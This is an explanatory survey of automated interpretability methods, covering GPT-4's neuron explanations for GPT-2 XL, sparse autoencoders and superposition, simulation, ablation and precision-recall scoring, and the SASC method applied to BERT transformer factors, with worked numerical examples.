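# Automated interpretability methods compared by target model, explainer model and feature type

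## How one language model explains the parts of another

Automated interpretability uses one language model to explain, in short, plain phrases, what the internal parts of another respond to. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and it computes a very large number of intermediate values to make each prediction. Training determines what each value tracks, so researchers have to find this out afterwards.

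Researchers used to inspect a model's parts by hand, collecting passages on which one part had a high value and looking for what the passages shared. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). Their employer, OpenAI, said it automated the work because hand inspection is hard to apply to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. The model under study is the target model, and the one that writes the explanations is the explainer model. Below, "feature" means any part that gets an explanation.

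### Neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers (a vector) for each token. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the update in a form that comes to this:

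$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^{l}$ comes from the attention sublayer, which brings in information from other tokens. The term $m_i^{l}$ comes from the feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Researchers call the running sum $h$ the residual stream.

Neurons sit inside the feed-forward sublayer. It multiplies its input by one matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Between the two multiplications the vector is longer, typically four times as long as the residual stream is wide. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define a neuron as one of these intermediate dimensions. Neuron $j$ has its own weights $w_j$ and bias $b_j$, and for a token with input $x$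 its activation is the single number

$$z_j = \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

A 200-token passage yields 200 activations for one neuron, most of them low and a few high. An explanation of the neuron is a guess at what the tokens with high activations have in common.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The inputs that activate a neuron often have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. A short explanation of it must either list them all or name one and be wrong about the rest.

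The best-known account of why this happens is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore assign each property its own direction if it tolerates some interference, meaning that a property that is present also produces a weak signal along the directions of other properties.

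*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) deliberately produced the effect by training very small networks to store five properties in two dimensions and varying how often each property was absent. When the properties were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as the points of a regular pentagon.

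In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. If only the first property is present, with value 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 along each neighbour, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 along the other two. Adding a small negative bias and then setting negative numbers to zero (the ReLU) removes all four unwanted readings. But if the first and third properties are present together, the reading for the second, which is absent, is 0.62, while the readings for the two that are present are only 0.19 each. This kind of storage therefore works only when properties rarely occur together, which is why sparsity matters in what follows. If the two dimensions are neurons, each takes part in several of the five directions, so each is polysemantic.

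Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear which of their findings about superposition in toy networks would generalise to real ones, though the explanation has since become popular. A year later, Bricken and colleagues showed that a neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. They imagined a model with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron is on for only one input, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it is on for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that responds to two inputs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add that rotation alone can also make neurons polysemantic, because properties at right angles to each other still mix in the neurons if their directions do not line up with the neurons. According to their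 survey, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the meaningful directions are not the neurons, researchers can search for them instead. Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models without superposition, but abandoned that approach because the neurons stayed polysemantic. They then used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network trained on the activations of a finished model. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) independently used the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

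An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ from the target model into a longer vector $f(x)$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

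The first term is the reconstruction error. The second sums the entries of $f(x)$, which penalises using many of them at once, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

An SAE feature is a direction $d_i$, a column of the decoder matrix, together with its activation $f_i(x)$. Like a neuron, it has one activation value per token, so a procedure designed for neurons could be applied to SAE features almost unchanged.

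The penalty is necessary because $f(x)$ is longer than $x$, so an SAE without it could copy its input and learn nothing of interest. The penalty also makes the task solvable in principle, because a long vector cannot in general be worked out from a short one but often can be if most of its entries are zero. The lengths of the directions must be fixed too, or training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. Later designs replace the penalty because it tends to push down all activations, including useful ones. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE sets activations below a threshold to zero.

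Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give 16,384 to 262,144 features as the typical range in *DECODE*, with usually less than 1% of them active on a given input. Researchers can train an SAE on the feed-forward sublayer, the attention output or the residual stream. There was little reason to expect single coordinates of the residual stream to mean anything.

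However, the SAE loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features, and those features need not be intelligible. Kim and colleagues describe pairs of SAE features that split one concept arbitrarily, though each looks coherent when inspected alone. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work indicating that some properties may not be single directions. An SAE feature is often easier to explain than a neuron, but it isn't guaranteed to have a single meaning.

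### The procedure in four steps

Most systems since 2023 use the same procedure, whether they explain neurons or SAE features. In a hypothetical example, SAE feature 5,120 from a middle layer of a target model is active on units of weight and volume that follow a number.

First, researchers run a large body of text through the target model and record the feature's activation on every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used ten million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256. Feature 5,120 might be active on four thousand of those tokens. The choice of text matters because this method cannot explain a feature that is never active in the sample. In one SAE with about 131,000 features, 15% were never active in the web text, but this fell to 1% when Paulo and colleagues switched to text closer to the SAE's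 training data.

The second step is to choose exemplars, the excerpts that the explainer model will receive. Suppose the strongest activations of feature 5,120 all come from recipes ("200 grams of flour", "two cups of sugar"), and the weaker ones from a medicine leaflet ("5 milligrams twice daily") and a note about fuel ("40 litres of diesel"). An explainer model given only the top exemplars would receive only recipes. Paulo and colleagues found that, in general, top exemplars lead to clear explanations that miss much of what a feature does, while exemplars drawn evenly from all levels of activation can lead to explanations too vague to be useful.

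Third, the explainer model gets the exemplars, with the active tokens marked, and an instruction to state what the exemplars have in common. For example, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) uses an instruction that tells the explainer model to consider only the words before an activation and forbids it to list the marked words. For feature 5,120, the top exemplars might produce "units of measurement in cooking recipes", while a wider selection might produce "units of measurement after a number".

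A fluent summary of a handful of excerpts may sound right, but it is weak evidence of what a feature represents. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which the top exemplars of random directions formed a coherent pattern about as often as those of real neurons. The fourth step therefore tests the explanation on text that was not used to write it. Another language model, the scorer, receives the explanation and the new text and predicts where the feature is active. It may predict a value for every token, in which case the simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. It may instead only classify whether each text activates the feature, which gives a detection score.

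The second kind of test might use ten new texts. Three recipes, a leaflet and a fuel receipt activate feature 5,120, and the other five texts, including a race report that mentions 42 kilometres, do not. With the recipe explanation, the scorer picks out only the three recipes and gets eight of ten right. With the broader explanation, it finds all five texts that activate the feature but wrongly adds the race report, and gets nine right. The broader explanation scores higher but is still wrong, because it covers distances and the feature does not.

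An explanation written from exemplars describes how a feature correlates with the input but not how it affects later computation, and no amount of held-out text removes this limit. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and the exemplars would be the same in either case.

### Three choices and a score

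Systems that follow these steps differ mainly in the target model they explain, the explainer model that writes the explanations, and whether the features are neurons or SAE features. Names common in this literature, such as "GPT-Explain" and "Transluce-Explain", are labels that Kopf and colleagues used in their later comparison of such systems.

The score is a fourth choice, and it complicates any comparison of the other three. The recipe explanation of feature 5,120 lost its two points because of the exemplars, not the feature. But the same explanation could score just as low on an SAE feature that is active on both recipes and scattered unrelated passages, and a better explainer model would then help little. Kim and colleagues point out that a low score does not separate the faults of the SAE from those of the explainer model. They also note that different scoring methods can rate the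 same explanation differently. Detection, for instance, is more lenient than simulation, because the scorer need not find the token on which the feature is active.

High scores also need careful interpretation. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. They also point out that a feature can be described well in words even if the target model never uses it.

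## GPT-Explain on the neurons of GPT-2 XL

OpenAI released GPT-Explain, a collection of explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, on 9 May 2023. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers with 6,400 feed-forward neurons each, or 307,200 in all. GPT-4 wrote each neuron's explanation and, as the simulator, used it to predict the neuron's activations, so a high score means that GPT-4 predicted well from its own explanation.

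### From activations to an explanation

OpenAI ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, GPT-4 then received the five excerpts with the highest activations. These figures come from *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives 50,000 excerpts and the top 20 instead, but Lee and colleagues' figures are probably more reliable because they worked directly with OpenAI's published code.

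Each neuron has its own range of activations, so the procedure converts them to whole numbers from 0 to 10. It scales the largest activation in the neuron's excerpts to 10 and the others in proportion, and sets negative activations to 0. If the largest is 2.4, for instance, an activation of 1.3 becomes 5.

The prompt puts each token on its own line, followed by a tab and a number for the neuron's activation on that token. Most of the numbers are 0. The prompt begins with a few worked examples for other neurons to show GPT-4 how to answer. The answers are short phrases such as "days of the week" or "color-related words". According to Lee and colleagues, this layout takes four times as many tokens as the text alone, and a full prompt averages 2,338 tokens.

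### How the simulator predicts each token

The simulator receives the explanation and a new excerpt in the same one-token-per-line layout, with "unknown" in place of each number.

The simulator does not have to write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the procedure reads off the probabilities of the numbers 0 to 10 at each "unknown". It discards whatever probability went to other tokens, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and takes the average. If $p_t(k)$ is the rescaled probability of the number $k$ at token $t$, the simulated activation is

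$$s_t = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\,p_t(k)$$

Suppose the simulator assigns a probability of 20% to "0", 40% to "8", 20% to "10" and the remaining 20% to tokens that are not numbers. After rescaling, the three numbers have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, so the simulated activation is 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.5.

This way, the simulator predicts the neuron's activations for a whole excerpt in one pass. Each prediction depends only on the token itself and the text before it. The same limit applies to GPT-2 XL, so the simulator has all the text that could affect the neuron's activation.

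The method requires access to the simulator's probabilities. Lee and colleagues could not get these for GPT-4 through OpenAI's public API, so they used the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and could not reproduce OpenAI's scores exactly. The research lab Transluce later trained its own simulator.

### The simulation score

For true activations $a_t$ and simulated activations $s_t$, the simulation score is their correlation over all the tokens in the test excerpts:

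$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score near 0 means that the simulation is useless.

Take a hypothetical neuron that responds to citrus fruit, and a test excerpt of only five tokens from a café menu:

| | iced | lemon | mint | orange | tea |
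|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Simulated from "citrus fruit" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Simulated from "fruit and herbs" | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The true activations average 3, and their differences from that average are −3, 5, −3, 3 and −2. The simulation from "citrus fruit" also averages 3, with differences of −3, 7, −3, 2 and −3. The products of the paired differences add up to 65, and the squares add up to 56 and 80, so the score is 65/√(56 × 80) ≈ 0.97. The simulation from "fruit and herbs" averages 5. Its products add up to 35 and its squares to 100, so its score is 35/√(56 × 100) ≈ 0.47.

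Correlation does not depend on scale, so the simulator's 0-to-10 predictions do not have to match the neuron's real activations in size. Halving all the predictions would leave both scores unchanged.

The broader explanation loses half its score here only because the menu mentions mint. In an excerpt without herbs, both explanations could score 0.97. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, similarly argues that simulation favours recall (the share of real activations that an explanation catches) over precision (the share of its predictions that are right). In its example, a neuron responds to "stop" only in some contexts, but a simulator given a vague explanation can mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

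### Which excerpts to test on

The score also depends heavily on the choice of test excerpts. Most neurons are rarely active, so a handful of random excerpts may contain no strong activation, even though random text seems the fairest choice. The correlation then depends on a few weak, stray values. Polysemantic neurons add to the difficulty because a short explanation rarely covers them in full.

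OpenAI also reported "top-and-random" scores. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes the test set for each neuron as ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. The top excerpts ensure that there is activity to predict, and the random ones lower the score of an explanation that predicts activity everywhere. Top-and-random scores are higher than random-only scores, but they test explanations less broadly. The top test excerpts can be as one-sided as the top exemplars, so an explanation that leaves out a neuron's weaker responses can still score well.

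### How the explanations scored

OpenAI said that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly. At the time of the announcement, just over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues later counted about 1,700 in the released data, or 0.6% of the total. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the average score in layer 10 was 0.147, and scores fell further in deeper layers. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 0.8 corresponds to 64% and 0.147 to about 2%.

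The neurons with the highest scores are mostly in the early layers, and OpenAI found most of them "not very interesting". It also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 failed to explain. As a baseline, OpenAI predicted activations from a lookup table of each token's average activation, which is enough for a neuron that always responds to the same word. A copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists clusters of neurons for which GPT-4's explanations worked well and predictions from the tokens alone did not, so the explanations sometimes capture context.

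Low scores are partly due to GPT-4's limitations. Contractors paid by OpenAI wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 was also a worse simulator than people were. These comparisons don't show how high a perfect explainer model could score, since some neurons may have no short explanation.

Using GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator also risks what Atkinson and Feucht call steganography, where an explanation helps the simulator in ways that a human reader cannot follow. OpenAI checked for this by asking people to judge the explanations, and the judges preferred the higher-scoring ones.

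### Attempts to raise the scores

To improve explanations, OpenAI had GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples, ran them through GPT-2 XL and gave GPT-4 the resulting activations so that it could revise its explanation. For the citrus neuron, GPT-4 might start with "fruit and herbs" and propose a sentence about basil. The neuron would stay inactive, and GPT-4 could then drop "herbs" from the explanation. This kind of revision raised scores. It also gives GPT-4 text on which the neuron might have been active but was not, which the top excerpts cannot provide.

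OpenAI also varied the size of the models. Explanations improved slowly as the explainer model grew. Scores were much lower for larger target models, which OpenAI suggested may be because later layers are harder to explain. OpenAI's long-term aim was to interpret its largest models, and it expected explanations to improve as its models did, but in these experiments enlarging the target lowered scores more than enlarging the explainer raised them. Target models trained with different activation functions, the $\sigma$ in the formula for a neuron, did get higher scores, but this would not help with a model that has already been trained.

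The largest improvement came from explaining directions in activation space instead of individual neurons. OpenAI started with a random direction in a layer's activation space and had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations. It then held the simulated activations fixed and adjusted the direction so that its true activations correlated better with them. Repeating these two steps brings the direction and its explanation into closer agreement. In layer 10, this produced directions with an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The average direction scored better than about 98.5% of the neurons.

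This fits the idea that the meaningful directions in a network do not line up with its neurons, which also motivated work on sparse autoencoders later that year. But the evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because the procedure changed each direction to raise its score and left the neurons as they were.

### Replacing the neuron with its simulation

Correlation treats a neuron's activations as numbers to predict, whether or not they matter to the target model. OpenAI's more demanding test, ablation scoring, puts the simulated activations in the neuron's place and measures how much the model's output changes. Let $m(x)$ be GPT-2 XL's normal output on text $x$, $m_s(x)$ its output with the simulated activations, and $m_\mu(x)$ its output with the neuron held at its average. The score is

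$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(m_s(x),\,m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(m_\mu(x),\,m(x)\big)\right]}$$

Here $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over token positions. It measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are and is 0 when they are identical. If holding the neuron at its average shifts the output by 0.020 and replacing it with the simulation shifts the output by 0.005, the ablation score is 0.75. A simulation that shifts the output as much as the average does scores 0.

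OpenAI found that correlation scores tracked ablation scores reasonably well, and it used correlation for most of its work because ablation scoring takes a lot of compute. Even a perfect ablation score would not show what later layers do with the neuron's signal.

### The dataset and a bug

OpenAI released the explanations with their scores, the simulated activations, and text excerpts from several levels of activation. This let other researchers audit the explanations without paying for 307,200 runs of GPT-4, and Kopf and colleagues later re-tested some of them. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes simulation scoring as a popular way to evaluate explanations of language models and adapts it to neurons in image models.

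In July 2023 OpenAI added explanations for GPT-2 Small, made with a slightly different method, and warned that the results for the two models are not directly comparable. On 30 August it announced a bug. It had run the models with a faster approximation of GELU, GPT-2's activation function, so all the activations behind the explanations and scores were slightly wrong. For GPT-2 Small the median error was 0.009, and one value in a thousand was off by more than about 0.17. These errors should rarely change a number on the 0-to-10 scale when a neuron's activations are large, but they could matter for a neuron whose highest activation is only a few tenths. OpenAI gave no error figures for GPT-2 XL.

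### Simpler prompts

Lee and colleagues suspected that the long columns of tokens and numbers made GPT-4's task unnecessarily hard. They tried four other layouts, all of which keep the text readable and mark only the most active tokens. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as explainer models. The simulation scores are averages over randomly chosen neurons, with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator. Five of the paper's authors rated the explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which layout had produced each one.

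| Layout | Tokens per prompt | Score, GPT-3.5 | Score, GPT-4 | Rating, GPT-3.5 | Rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's token–number pairs | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Text, then a list of active tokens | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Text with active tokens in brackets | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Brackets and list | 1,032 | 0.124 | 0.119 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
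| Brackets and list with values | 1,360 | 0.109 | 0.122 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

For GPT-3.5, the layout made a clear difference. The project page of *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* gives the example of a neuron in layer 36. With OpenAI's layout, GPT-3.5 explained it as "words related to financial markets and economic conditions", which the raters gave 1.4. With the plain list of active tokens, GPT-3.5 identified the preposition "to", and the rating rose to 4.8. Presumably the excerpts happened to be about finance, and GPT-3.5 missed the nonzero activations on "to" among the zeros.

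With GPT-4, the differences between layouts were not statistically significant, so the layout does not explain why OpenAI's scores were so low. A shorter prompt does cut the cost by more than half.

The raters saw only neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, which helps explain why their ratings were high when simulation scores were about 0.12. When Lee and colleagues explained such neurons again with GPT-4 and OpenAI's layout, the average score was 0.23. Some drop is expected, because selecting neurons with high scores favors those that scored well partly by chance. The weaker simulator and the missing revision step may account for the rest. Simulation scores depend on the set-up as much as on the neuron.

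### Testing the best explanations

Huang and colleagues took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and tested whether each was active on everything its explanation covered, and on nothing else. For the first test, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence containing each one. For the second, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered it. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

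On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the examples that fit its explanation (precision), and the explanation fit 50% of the examples that activated the neuron (recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.56. It was 0 when Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons. The neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

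A partly wrong explanation can score 0.8 if the test excerpts don't include the text it gets wrong. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if a test excerpt contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all excerpts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random test excerpts does is $1-(1-p)^5$, or about $5p$ when $p$ is small. For a number that occurs in one excerpt in a thousand, that is about 0.5%. Unless a top excerpt also mentions 2001, the explanation will almost always get a perfect score although half of it is wrong.

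Huang and colleagues' own test is strict because it counts a neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero, so a faint response counts as much as the strongest one. OpenAI had claimed only that these explanations cover most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", so part of the low recall may come from weak activations outside that claim. The low precision is harder to excuse, since a neuron explained as responding to days of the week should respond to Thursday. Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the simulation score, but this is weak evidence about simulation scores in general because all 300 neurons had scores in the narrow range above 0.8.

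Some errors come from ambiguous wording. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes cheese or other Italian dishes. Others take the form "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features and their explanations, has kept using OpenAI's prompt with newer explainer models such as GPT-4o, under the name *oai_token-act-pair*. A revised version from May 2025, *np_token-act-pair-logits*, instructs the explainer model to be concise and leave out phrases like "related to".

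Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons have the effects that their explanations suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the activation it has in "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran such swaps on growing groups of neurons, in tasks about numbers, verb tense and capital cities. They selected the neurons by GPT-4's explanations, at random, or by how closely the neurons' activations matched the relevant words in the test inputs.

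Neurons selected by their explanations had about as much effect as random ones, except on number tasks, where they had somewhat more. Neurons selected by their activations had far more effect on every task, although this method had the advantage of using the test inputs themselves. The layers therefore contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the explanations identified them poorly.

But better explanations might not have been enough. In the first layer, the best-matched fifth of the neurons accounted for only 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues also found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. They concluded that individual neurons are probably the wrong unit to explain.

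## SASC on BERT

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's explanations on examples that a language model had written to fit them. Singh, Hsu and colleagues had already used generated text for the standard score of their method, Summarize and Score (SASC), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*. They posted their preprint on 17 May 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-Explain, and described OpenAI's work as concurrent. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* wrongly puts SASC first, ahead of GPT-Explain, in its chronological table of methods, and wrongly lists SASC's features as neurons of BERT, a language model from 2018.

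SASC explains "text modules", a term for any function that takes a text and returns one number, such as the probability a model assigns to a particular next token. A neuron is also a text module if its activations are averaged over the text. SASC uses only the module's inputs and outputs, so the same procedure works on part of a language model and on a statistical model of a brain region.

### From three-word phrases to a score

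Singh and colleagues first look for short phrases that produce a high output from the module. They run every distinct three-word sequence (trigram) in a body of text through it. For BERT they used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia text that contains about 9.2 million distinct trigrams. They then give GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) 30 trigrams chosen at random from the 50 with the highest output and ask what theme they share. GPT-3 proposes five candidate explanations.

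In the second step, GPT-3 writes ten short texts that fit each candidate and ten that do not. The module processes all twenty, and the candidate's score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[f(\text{Text}^{+})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(\text{Text}^{-})\right]}{\sigma_f}$$

Here $\text{Text}^{+}$ stands for the texts that fit, $\text{Text}^{-}$ for those that do not, and $\sigma_f$ for the standard deviation of the module's output over the original body of text. SASC returns the candidate with the highest score.

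Suppose a module responds to musical instruments, with $\sigma_f$ = 0.4, and GPT-3 generates the candidate explanations "musical instruments" and "classical music". If the module's response averages 1.5 on texts about instruments and 0.3 on unrelated texts, "musical instruments" scores (1.5 − 0.3)/0.4 = 3. Texts about classical music mention instruments only sometimes, so the response to them might average 0.9, for a score of 1.5. But "violins" could also score 3, because every text about violins is about an instrument. The score therefore penalises explanations that are too broad but not those that are too narrow. EleutherAI made roughly the opposite complaint about simulation, that it is too lenient on vague explanations.

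The highest possible score also depends on how often the module responds. If a module is either on or off, and is on for a share $p$ of the corpus, a perfect explanation scores $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is about 3.3 for a module that is on 10% of the time and about 10 for one that is on 1% of the time. A score of 3 is therefore close to the maximum for the first module but mediocre for the second. These scores also can't be converted into simulation scores, which cannot exceed 1.

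### Generated text compared with simulation

In SASC, the language model writes the text and the module supplies the activations, whereas a simulator predicts them. SASC therefore needs neither a value for each token nor access to the scorer's token probabilities. Feldhus and Kopf object that a high simulation score may reflect the simulator's skill at matching patterns. This objection is weaker for SASC because it measures the module's own response.

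The score depends on how well GPT-3 writes the requested texts. Singh and colleagues warn that the score is biased if the unrelated texts are not neutral. For an explanation such as "praise for a film", GPT-3 might write insults instead of something unconnected, which could widen the gap. They suggest using random samples from a general corpus instead. PRISM later used a random control set, but with a different statistic.

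The larger weakness is in the first step, which uses three-word phrases. These are too short to reveal a feature that responds to a repeated sentence or to a word's position in a passage. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that SASC fails on such patterns and describes only a module's strongest responses. OpenAI's 64-token excerpts provide more context.

### Modules with known answers

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a typical feature in a language model, so Singh and colleagues first built 54 artificial modules whose correct explanations were known. Each uses an embedding model, which turns text into a vector that reflects its meaning. The module outputs the negative distance between the vectors for the input and a fixed phrase such as "math" or "crime", so its output is highest for text close in meaning to the phrase.

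They then counted how often SASC recovered the phrase or an equivalent. They also ran a version that summarises the top trigrams but skips the scoring step.

| Setting | SASC | Without scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Trigrams from text on the module's own topic | 88% | 75% |
| Trigrams from a randomly chosen dataset | 67% | 54% |
| Noise added to the module's outputs in the first step | 68% | 46% |

The scoring step helped in every setting, most of all when noise had corrupted the list of top trigrams. This is good evidence for generating several candidate explanations and testing them. Explanations with higher scores were also more often correct. The choice of language model mattered less than scoring. When the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 replaced GPT-3, accuracy was 87% with LLaMA-2 writing the explanations and 85% with it writing the test texts.

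The 88% figure is probably close to a best case. Each module responds to a single topic that a short phrase can name, as SASC assumes, and the trigrams come from text about that topic. The marking was also fairly generous. Singh and colleagues started with keyword matches and corrected them by hand, but the keywords for the module built from "pro-life" included "abortion", which would fit the opposite view equally well. The figure was 81.5% under a stricter automatic check that required each explanation to be closer in meaning to its own module's answer than to any other.

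SASC's failures include explaining a module for "ungrammatical" text as "language" and one for "subjective" text as "art and expression". Grammar and tone are hard to recognise from a list of three-word phrases.

### What the BERT modules are

BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides of them. Singh and colleagues could have explained its neurons, but they chose "transformer factors", which come from Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. A transformer factor is a direction in the space of BERT's layer outputs. Yun and colleagues had found that the individual coordinates of these outputs were not meaningful, so they looked for a set of directions $\Phi$ that could rebuild each output vector $x$ from a few of its members:

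$$\alpha(x) = \arg\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\; \lVert x - \Phi\alpha \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_1$$

The columns of $\Phi$ are the factors, and the entries of $\alpha$ are their activations. The loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same two terms, but an SAE's encoder computes the activations in one step, while Yun and colleagues solved this minimisation afresh for every vector. They learned the factors by alternately solving for the activations with $\Phi$ fixed and adjusting $\Phi$ with the activations fixed.

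SASC on BERT belongs with the work on SAE features because it explains transformer factors, which are directions in a dictionary. The factors are not strictly SAE features, and the dictionary is small by later standards, with 1,500 directions for 768-dimensional vectors. Later tables label the factors as neurons, possibly because the preprint's introduction gives a neuron as its first example of a text module.

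Yun and colleagues used one dictionary for all of BERT's layers, and a factor's meaning can shift from layer to layer. At the bottom of the network, factor 30 responds to the word "left" in any sense, but by layer 4 it responds only to the verb, as in "he left the house". Its activation in layer 4 separates the verb from other uses about as well as a version of BERT trained to tag parts of speech. Singh and colleagues therefore treated each factor in each of 13 layers (BERT's 12 and its input) as a separate module, for a total of 19,500 modules.

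Yun and colleagues computed activations for each token, but a text module must return one number per text. Singh and colleagues therefore averaged BERT's vectors over all the tokens of a text before solving for the factors' activations. If a factor is active on only one word of a twelve-word sentence, averaging cuts its contribution to a twelfth, and the sparsity penalty may then remove it.

### SASC against human labels

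Yun and colleagues had labelled some of the factors by hand, and Singh and colleagues scored 31 of these labels in the same way as SASC's explanations. SASC's explanation scored higher in 61% of cases, and its average score was 1.6, compared with 1.0 for the human labels. Singh and colleagues concluded that SASC's explanations can be similar in quality to human ones.

Factor 2 in layer 4 and factor 195 in layer 10 account for the whole difference in the averages. Without them, the averages are about 1.0 for SASC and 1.1 for the human labels. The table shows these two factors and four others, with the wording shortened.

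| Factor (layer) | Human label | Score | SASC explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (4) | "mind" as a noun | 0.77 | thinking, remembering, having memories | 11.19 |
| 195 (10) | lists of nouns | −0.83 | aspects of culture, such as art, music, literature | 9.83 |
| 30 (4) | "left" as a verb | 4.44 | leaving or being left | 0.90 |
| 13 (10) | unit conversions in parentheses | −0.11 | names of places, people or things | −0.10 |
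| 297 (10) | repeated text | −0.36 | versions or translations | 0.98 |
| 322 (10) | the start of a biography | 0.19 | weapons and warfare | 0.38 |

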